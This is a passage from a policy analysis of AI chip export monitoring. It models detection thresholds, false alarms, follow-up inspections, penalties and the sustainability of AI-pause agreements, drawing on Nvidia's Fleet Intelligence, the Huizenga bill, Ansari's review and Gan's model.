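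Nvidia, which designs most advanced AI chips, has started to inspect as well. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require neoclouds outside the United States to install its free monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the program is open source and sends operating data from the server to Nvidia. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia plans physical inspections after delivery but has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties.

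A vendor's payoffs differ from a regulator's because the vendor may lose a customer by making a false accusation and bears only part of the harm when chips reach a forbidden user. In the fixed-test game, the odds of a violation are proportional to the ratio e/(c − a), which is 0.1 in the running example. If the ratio were 1 for a vendor, violations would be about ten times as common with the same software. Threatening the vendor with penalties would lower the ratio by making an undetected violation worse for it.

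### How ready the alarm sources are

Industry statements conflict on whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled Nvidia's representatives privately telling him they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this, but about two weeks later it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Some form of location check is therefore feasible, although Nvidia's announcements do not give its error rates.

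*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the engineering literature and rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale, from "currently deployable" to "near-term", "requires R&D" and "speculative". The next table gives the ratings for four possible sources of alarms. The benign causes are plausible examples, not findings from the review.

| Source | What raises an alarm | Possible benign cause | Ansari's rating |
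|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | A chip is missing or its casing shows signs of opening | Poor records, careless repair | Currently deployable |
| Location check by signal delay | The reply is late or never comes | Slow network, outage | Near-term in software, requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Remote attestation | The chip's signed report on its own state is missing or wrong | Failed update, lost connection | Near-term with commercial hardware, requires R&D against states |
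| Sealed enclosure with sensors | A sensor registers a break | Shock, heat, wear | Requires R&D |

Ansari's rating for physical inspection applies to ordinary visits to data centres. The most demanding inspections, which combine short-notice visits with destructive testing of sample chips, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", according to a study that Ansari cites.

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, provided that only that chip could have signed the answer. A late answer doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because a slow network also delays replies. The inspector can therefore send several signals and use the fastest reply. If 20% of replies are late by chance, sending five signals instead of one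 reduces the false alarm rate from 20% to 0.03%. A data centre with a permanently slow connection would still fail every time.

Even a perfect location check misses some violations. When a Chinese company rents computing from a data centre in Malaysia, the chips stay at their approved location, so this violation is no more likely to set off a location alarm than honest use. New Commerce Department rules on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026 according to TecnoAndroid, address this gap. Enforcing them requires information about customers, which a sensor on a chip doesn't supply.

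Sealed enclosures are further from use. Ansari reviews a design by Petrie and colleagues, who are confident that some variant will work but expect early versions to compromise on security. They estimate that high physical security could take several years. In their design, the chip can erase its keys or permanently disable itself when a sensor registers an intrusion. In the model, this imposes a large part of the penalty before any follow-up inspection. If false alarms permanently disabled 1% of 100,000 chips belonging to honest owners in a year, and each chip cost $30,000, the owners would lose $30 million worth of working chips. If the sensors only recorded intrusions, a false alarm would lead to an inspection at most.

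This is one reason to aim at detecting tampering rather than preventing it. O'Gara and colleagues consider strong anti-tamper techniques essential, whereas Ansari argues that protection need not be perfect and distinguishes three kinds of adversary. For companies and well-resourced non-state groups, getting around the controls only has to cost more than complying. For states, which can afford specialised laboratories, tampering only has to leave evidence that an inspector can find later. Ansari compares this with the IAEA, which does not physically stop a state from diverting nuclear material but tries to make sure it would detect diversion.

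Resistance and evidence can substitute for each other in the deterrence condition. Suppose that tampering costs the owner k whether or not anyone notices. If false alarms cost almost nothing, the detection probability needed for deterrence falls from d/(b + d) to

(d − k)/(b + d)

With b and d both equal to 1, a tampering cost k of 0.5 lowers the required detection probability from 50% to 25%. Huizenga's text would have Commerce estimate the cost of tampering with chips at scale, which corresponds to k.

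Ansari notes that no published study gives a false positive rate for detecting AI training from a facility's power use. Software that recognises training from other signals reached 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. The calculations below use false alarm rates of 5% and 0.135%, taken from the detector curve with δ = 3. No measurement of tamper sensors on AI chips supports either number.

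### What a diverter or a state stands to gain and lose

A commercial diverter buys chips legally and resells them to a forbidden customer at a higher price. Under Huizenga's text, breaking its rules counts as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That Act sets the maximum civil penalty at $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, and the government can also bar an offender from exporting.

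Civil fines alone give a simple estimate of the detection probability needed for deterrence. Suppose the diverter resells at a markup m, with all amounts measured in units of the legal price. Suppose also that the diverter has already been paid when the inspector finds the violation, and that the government collects a share s of the maximum fine. Then the gain from an undetected violation is d = m and the loss from a detected one is b = 2s − m. Since b + d = 2s, the required detection probability is m/(2s), which does not depend on the price of the chip.

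| Markup m | Share of the maximum fine collected | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 25% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 100% | 60% | 83% |
| 50% | 30% | 83% |
| 100% | 40% | None is enough |

In the last row, a diverter who is certain to be caught still makes a profit. Both inputs are guesses, because smugglers don't publish their markups and the share of the fine collected depends on whether the offender is an established cloud company or a shell company abroad with no assets. The table probably overstates the detection needed to deter an established company, since losing access to chips might cost it more than the fine. It may well understate the detection needed for a shell company, since the government might collect nothing.

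For a state, d is the military or economic value of the computing, and b depends on how other states react. US fines don't apply to a government that acquires chips through intermediaries. It may lose some of its supply and some goodwill, and if its gain is nine times that loss, the inspector has to detect 90% of violations to deter it. A state that belongs to an agreement it values has more to lose. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause the development of frontier AI. Its payoffs imply that a country gains 0.7 from a successful secret violation and loses 1.5 from a detected one, so a detection probability of 32% is enough. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and acknowledges having no evidence for the values of survival and strategic control behind them. The 90% and 32% figures therefore differ by a factor of about three because of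 assumptions that nobody can check.

### A sensor alarm followed by an inspection

Adding an inspection that examines different evidence works much better than moving the threshold of a single test. Suppose a sensor flags 5% of compliant chips and 91% of tampered chips. An inspector then examines every flagged chip, detects 90% of the tampered ones and wrongly reports tampering in 0.1% of the compliant ones. If ten chips in 100,000 have been tampered with, the results are as follows.

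| | Tampered chips | Compliant chips |
|---|---|---|
| All chips | 10 | 99,990 |
| Sensor alarm | 9.1 | 5,000 |
| Inspector reports tampering | 8.2 | 5 |

The whole procedure detects about 82% of tampering and wrongly accuses 0.005% of compliant chips. To match that rate of false accusations with the sensor alone, the inspector would have to raise its threshold until it detected only about 19% of tampering. In this example, about 62% of the inspector's reports are right, compared with only about one in 550 sensor alarms.

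At 82%, the procedure deters an owner whose gain is up to about 4.6 times the penalty. This is enough to deter the commercial diverters in the first two rows of the previous table, but it narrowly fails for those that require 83%, and it does not deter a state whose gain is nine times its loss. If the follow-up found every real case, as earlier sections assumed, the limit would be about 10 times the penalty instead of 4.6.

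With 100,000 chips, each round of tests leads to 5,000 follow-up inspections of compliant chips, or 60,000 a year if the tests are monthly. An inspector can combine inspections at the same site, but if the chips are spread evenly over 50 data centres, each centre will have about 100 false alarms a month. The alarms would then help an inspector decide which chips to open but not which data centres to visit.

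Huizenga's text allows time for verification and repair, which would reduce this burden. Suppose operators resolve 90% of the false alarms in that time, but 10% of the tampered chips also pass as repaired. Inspections of compliant chips then fall from 5,000 to 500, and the overall detection rate falls from 82% to 74%, which deters gains of up to 2.8 times the penalty. This is a good trade-off for inspecting ordinary companies, but it depends on how well the repair step distinguishes a fixed fault from a disguised one.

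These results assume that the inspection is as reliable after an alarm as on a randomly chosen chip. This assumption can fail in several ways.

If the owner learns of an alarm and has time to prepare for the visit, the inspector's chance of finding tampering might fall from 90% to 50%. The overall detection rate would then be 46%, and the procedure would deter only owners whose gain is below about 0.84 times the penalty. Rehman objects that the bill mentions "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or unannounced. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the bill does leave that choice to Commerce. The objection matters most for violations that an owner can reverse before a visit. A chip sold abroad will still be missing at an announced audit unless the owner can get it back or pass off another chip in its place.

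A single cause can also make a compliant chip fail both tests. If a casing cracks in transport, the crack may set off the sensor and also look like tampering to the inspector. Suppose that 5% of the chips with false alarms look suspicious to the inspector, instead of 0.1%. The number of compliant chips wrongly reported then rises from 5 to 250 in 100,000, and only about 3% of the reports are correct. Deterrence hardly changes, because a compliant owner's risk of being wrongly reported is still only 0.25% per chip. An inspector who checked only whether owners were deterred would miss this problem, which falls almost entirely on honest owners.

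Finally, the sensor and the inspection may miss the same tampering. Ansari thinks the more serious threat from states is that chips are compromised during design or manufacture, which could affect a whole production run. The inspector might then be comparing a suspect chip with a reference chip that has the same flaw. The 82% also combines two rates that may come from trials of different kinds of tampering. The owner will look for the kind that the sensor and the inspector together detect least often, so a trial has to test both stages on the same cases.

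### From one chip to a whole operator

Regulators usually license or punish companies rather than individual chips. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips and the inspector tests a random 1% of them with the threshold of the running example, which detects 50% of tampering and has a false alarm rate of 0.135%. If the operator has tampered with 1,000 chips, the sample will contain about ten of them, and about five will set off an alarm. The chance that at least one tampered chip sets off an alarm is about 99%. Sampling therefore makes large-scale tampering very hard to hide, even though each tampered chip has only a 0.5% chance of being sampled and detected.

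But a compliant operator can expect 1.35 false alarms in a sample of 1,000, and has about a 74% chance of at least one. If the inspector penalised every operator with an alarm, about three out of four honest operators would be penalised in each round. The penalty would also lose most of its deterrent effect, because an operator that had already profited from tampering would face it with a probability of nearly 100%, compared with 74% if it had complied. Tampering would be worthwhile whenever the profit exceeded about a quarter of the penalty. If only confirmed violations were penalised, the profit would have to exceed nearly the whole penalty.

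An inspector can do better by counting the alarms and auditing the whole operator only when there are several.

| Alarms needed for an audit | Compliant operators audited | Operators with 1,000 tampered chips audited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 88% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 76% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 61% |

This is another detector curve, for operators instead of chips. It assumes that false alarms are independent, but a network outage can cut off a whole data centre at once. The inspector should count simultaneous missed reports from one site as a single event, and check the affected chips once the connection returns. If the inspector ignored alarms during outages, owners could tamper with chips then without risk.

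Counting alarms also works badly against small violations. An operator that tampers with 100 chips instead of 1,000 has only a 12% chance of setting off four alarms, against 5% for a compliant operator. To deter tampering at this scale, the inspector has to follow up each alarm separately, and the penalty must be large enough to make up for the small chance of detection. The next table gives the smallest penalty that deters each scale of tampering, in units of the gain from one chip. It assumes that the follow-up confirms every real alarm, and that after one confirmed case the inspector finds all the tampered chips and the operator loses all its gains.

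| Chips tampered with | Chance of a confirmed case | Total penalty needed | Penalty needed per tampered chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 199 | 199 |
| 10 | 5% | 194 | 19 |
| 100 | 39% | 154 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 7 | 0.007 |

A penalty proportional to the number of tampered chips is therefore weakest where the inspector is least likely to detect anything. A large fixed penalty for any confirmed case, about 200 times the gain from tampering with one chip, deters tampering at every scale, but it would be unfair without an accurate follow-up. If the follow-up wrongly confirmed tampering in 0.1% of false alarms, a compliant operator would have about a 0.14% chance of paying the penalty in each round.

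The maximum civil fine in the Export Control Reform Act grows with the value of the transaction, so it acts as a penalty per chip once the transaction exceeds a few chips. If chips resell at a 50% markup and the fine is collected in full, it deters resale only when the detection probability is at least 25%. Under the sampling scheme above, an operator that resold fewer than about 58 of its 100,000 chips would expect to profit. Criminal prosecution and the loss of export rights would have to deter violations on this scale, because their severity depends less on the number of chips.

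Alarms still need confirmation when software monitors every chip. At the same 0.135% false alarm rate, one round of tests on the 100,000 chips that Fleet Intelligence covers would produce about 135 false alarms, and almost every large operator would have some.

### How growing compute raises the monitoring needed

A state's incentive to violate an agreement may change while the agreement lasts. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers two countries that have both stopped advancing their AI capabilities, with one six months behind the other. If the country that is behind secretly starts to advance again, the leader can respond only if it finds out before that country reaches the leader's frozen level. Gan calls the time this takes the response window. It shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later can run faster.

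Monitoring turns up evidence of a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month. In a window of w months, the chance of at least one finding is 1 − e^(−mw). In the notation used here, the deterrence condition without false alarms requires this to be at least d/(b + d), which gives

m ≥ ln(1 + d/b)/w

With a gain of 0.7 and a loss of 1.5, the numerator is 0.383. If the window is shorter, the required chance of detection is still 32%, but monitoring must work faster.

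| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings per month needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

Monitoring at a rate of m findings a month costs each country 27m, and mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept a rate above 0.056. The required rate passes this limit after 18.9 months, and the agreement can no longer be sustained. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, close to the end of the planned 36 months. If it cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible from the start. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. If it doubled every three months, the agreement could last only until month 10.9.

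A 32% chance of detection deters violations, but a violation that did happen would have a 68% chance of succeeding. A country that wanted to hold the chance of success to 10% would need about 0.19 findings a month at the start, more than three times the rate either side is willing to accept. The agreement therefore depends on Gan's payoffs being roughly right, and those payoffs are chosen values.

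Every finding in Gan's game is truthful and public, but Gan lists false findings among the complications that could make agreement harder. To estimate roughly how much harder, suppose that the country that is behind risks false findings while complying, at a tenth of the rate at which a violator risks true ones, and that a false finding ends the agreement just as a true one does. Complying is then worth less, so deterrence needs more monitoring, which both countries are willing to pay less for. Counting only the false findings that arrive within one response window, the shortest workable window rises from 6.9 to about 8.0 months, and the agreement lasts until about month 14 instead of 18.9.

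In chip monitoring, false alarms would probably become a bigger problem over time. The required rate of findings roughly doubles between the start of the pause and month 24. If the inspector met it by testing each chip twice as often at the same threshold, it would also get twice as many false alarms per chip, and the number of chips would be growing. An accurate follow-up inspection is therefore even more valuable in a pause agreement than in export control, since a false finding can restart a race.

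The threatened response to a true finding also has to be credible. In Gan's example, the leader does better to resume development than to wait while its rival advances, so the threat to resume is credible. But when Gan replaces the illustrative risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader prefers to wait during the first six months. No amount of monitoring deters a violation during that period, because the violator knows the leader will not resume development.

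### Binding a regulator to follow up

An export regulator faces a smaller version of this problem every month. In the two-stage example, only about one sensor alarm in 550 is real, so officials who judge each alarm on its merits will stop inspecting. When it writes its rules, the Commerce Department can limit the temptation to skip inspections.

Commerce should start with a threshold that lets its staff inspect every chip that sets off an alarm. Suppose that the sensor produces 5,000 false alarms but the staff can inspect only about 500 chips a round. If they pick one alarm in ten at random, the overall detection rate falls from 82% to 8%, and the procedure deters only owners whose gain from tampering is below 9% of the penalty. If Commerce instead sets the threshold so that 0.5% of compliant chips set off an alarm, and staff inspect every alarm, the sensor detects 66% of tampering and the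 overall detection rate is about 60%. With the same number of inspections, the procedure then deters owners whose gain is up to about 1.5 times the penalty.

The final rule can then make the inspection automatic. Huizenga's text lets Commerce set how long operators have to verify or repair a silent chip. The rule could also require an inspector to examine any chip still unconfirmed after that time, whatever the official in charge thinks of the case. If the statute says that the rule "may include" a reporting requirement, rather than that it "includes" one, Commerce could leave the requirement out or later drop it.

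Operators can help enforce the rule if an open alarm holds up their business. Commerce could hold an operator's next export licence until an inspector has closed that operator's alarms. An honest operator would then complain if nobody came, which would expose the regulator's neglect. This would also put pressure on inspectors to close cases without looking, so the rule should require evidence for each closure, such as a photograph of the casing and a fresh signed report from the chip. The delay must also be short, because a large operator will have false alarms in most rounds, and long delays would raise f and weaken the incentive to comply.

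Publishing the total number of alarms would make it hard to abandon the rule quietly. An owner with few chips would need a very long time to notice that the inspector had stopped raising alarms. But across 100,000 chips with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, each round should produce about 500 alarms, normally within about 45 either way. If someone raised the threshold enough to halve that number, the next report would show it. Outages would distort the total, so the report should list them separately. The total wouldn't show whether inspectors examined the chips properly, so a body outside Commerce would still need to plant test violations.

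Commerce will sometimes have good reasons to change the threshold, for example when a better sensor arrives or when a fault in one model causes thousands of alarms. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce must give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis before it waives the bill's requirements. The same procedure could apply to any change that reduces follow-up inspections, and the analysis would have to estimate how owners will respond to the new threshold. An official then couldn't justify a higher threshold just by pointing out that nearly all the alarms had been false.
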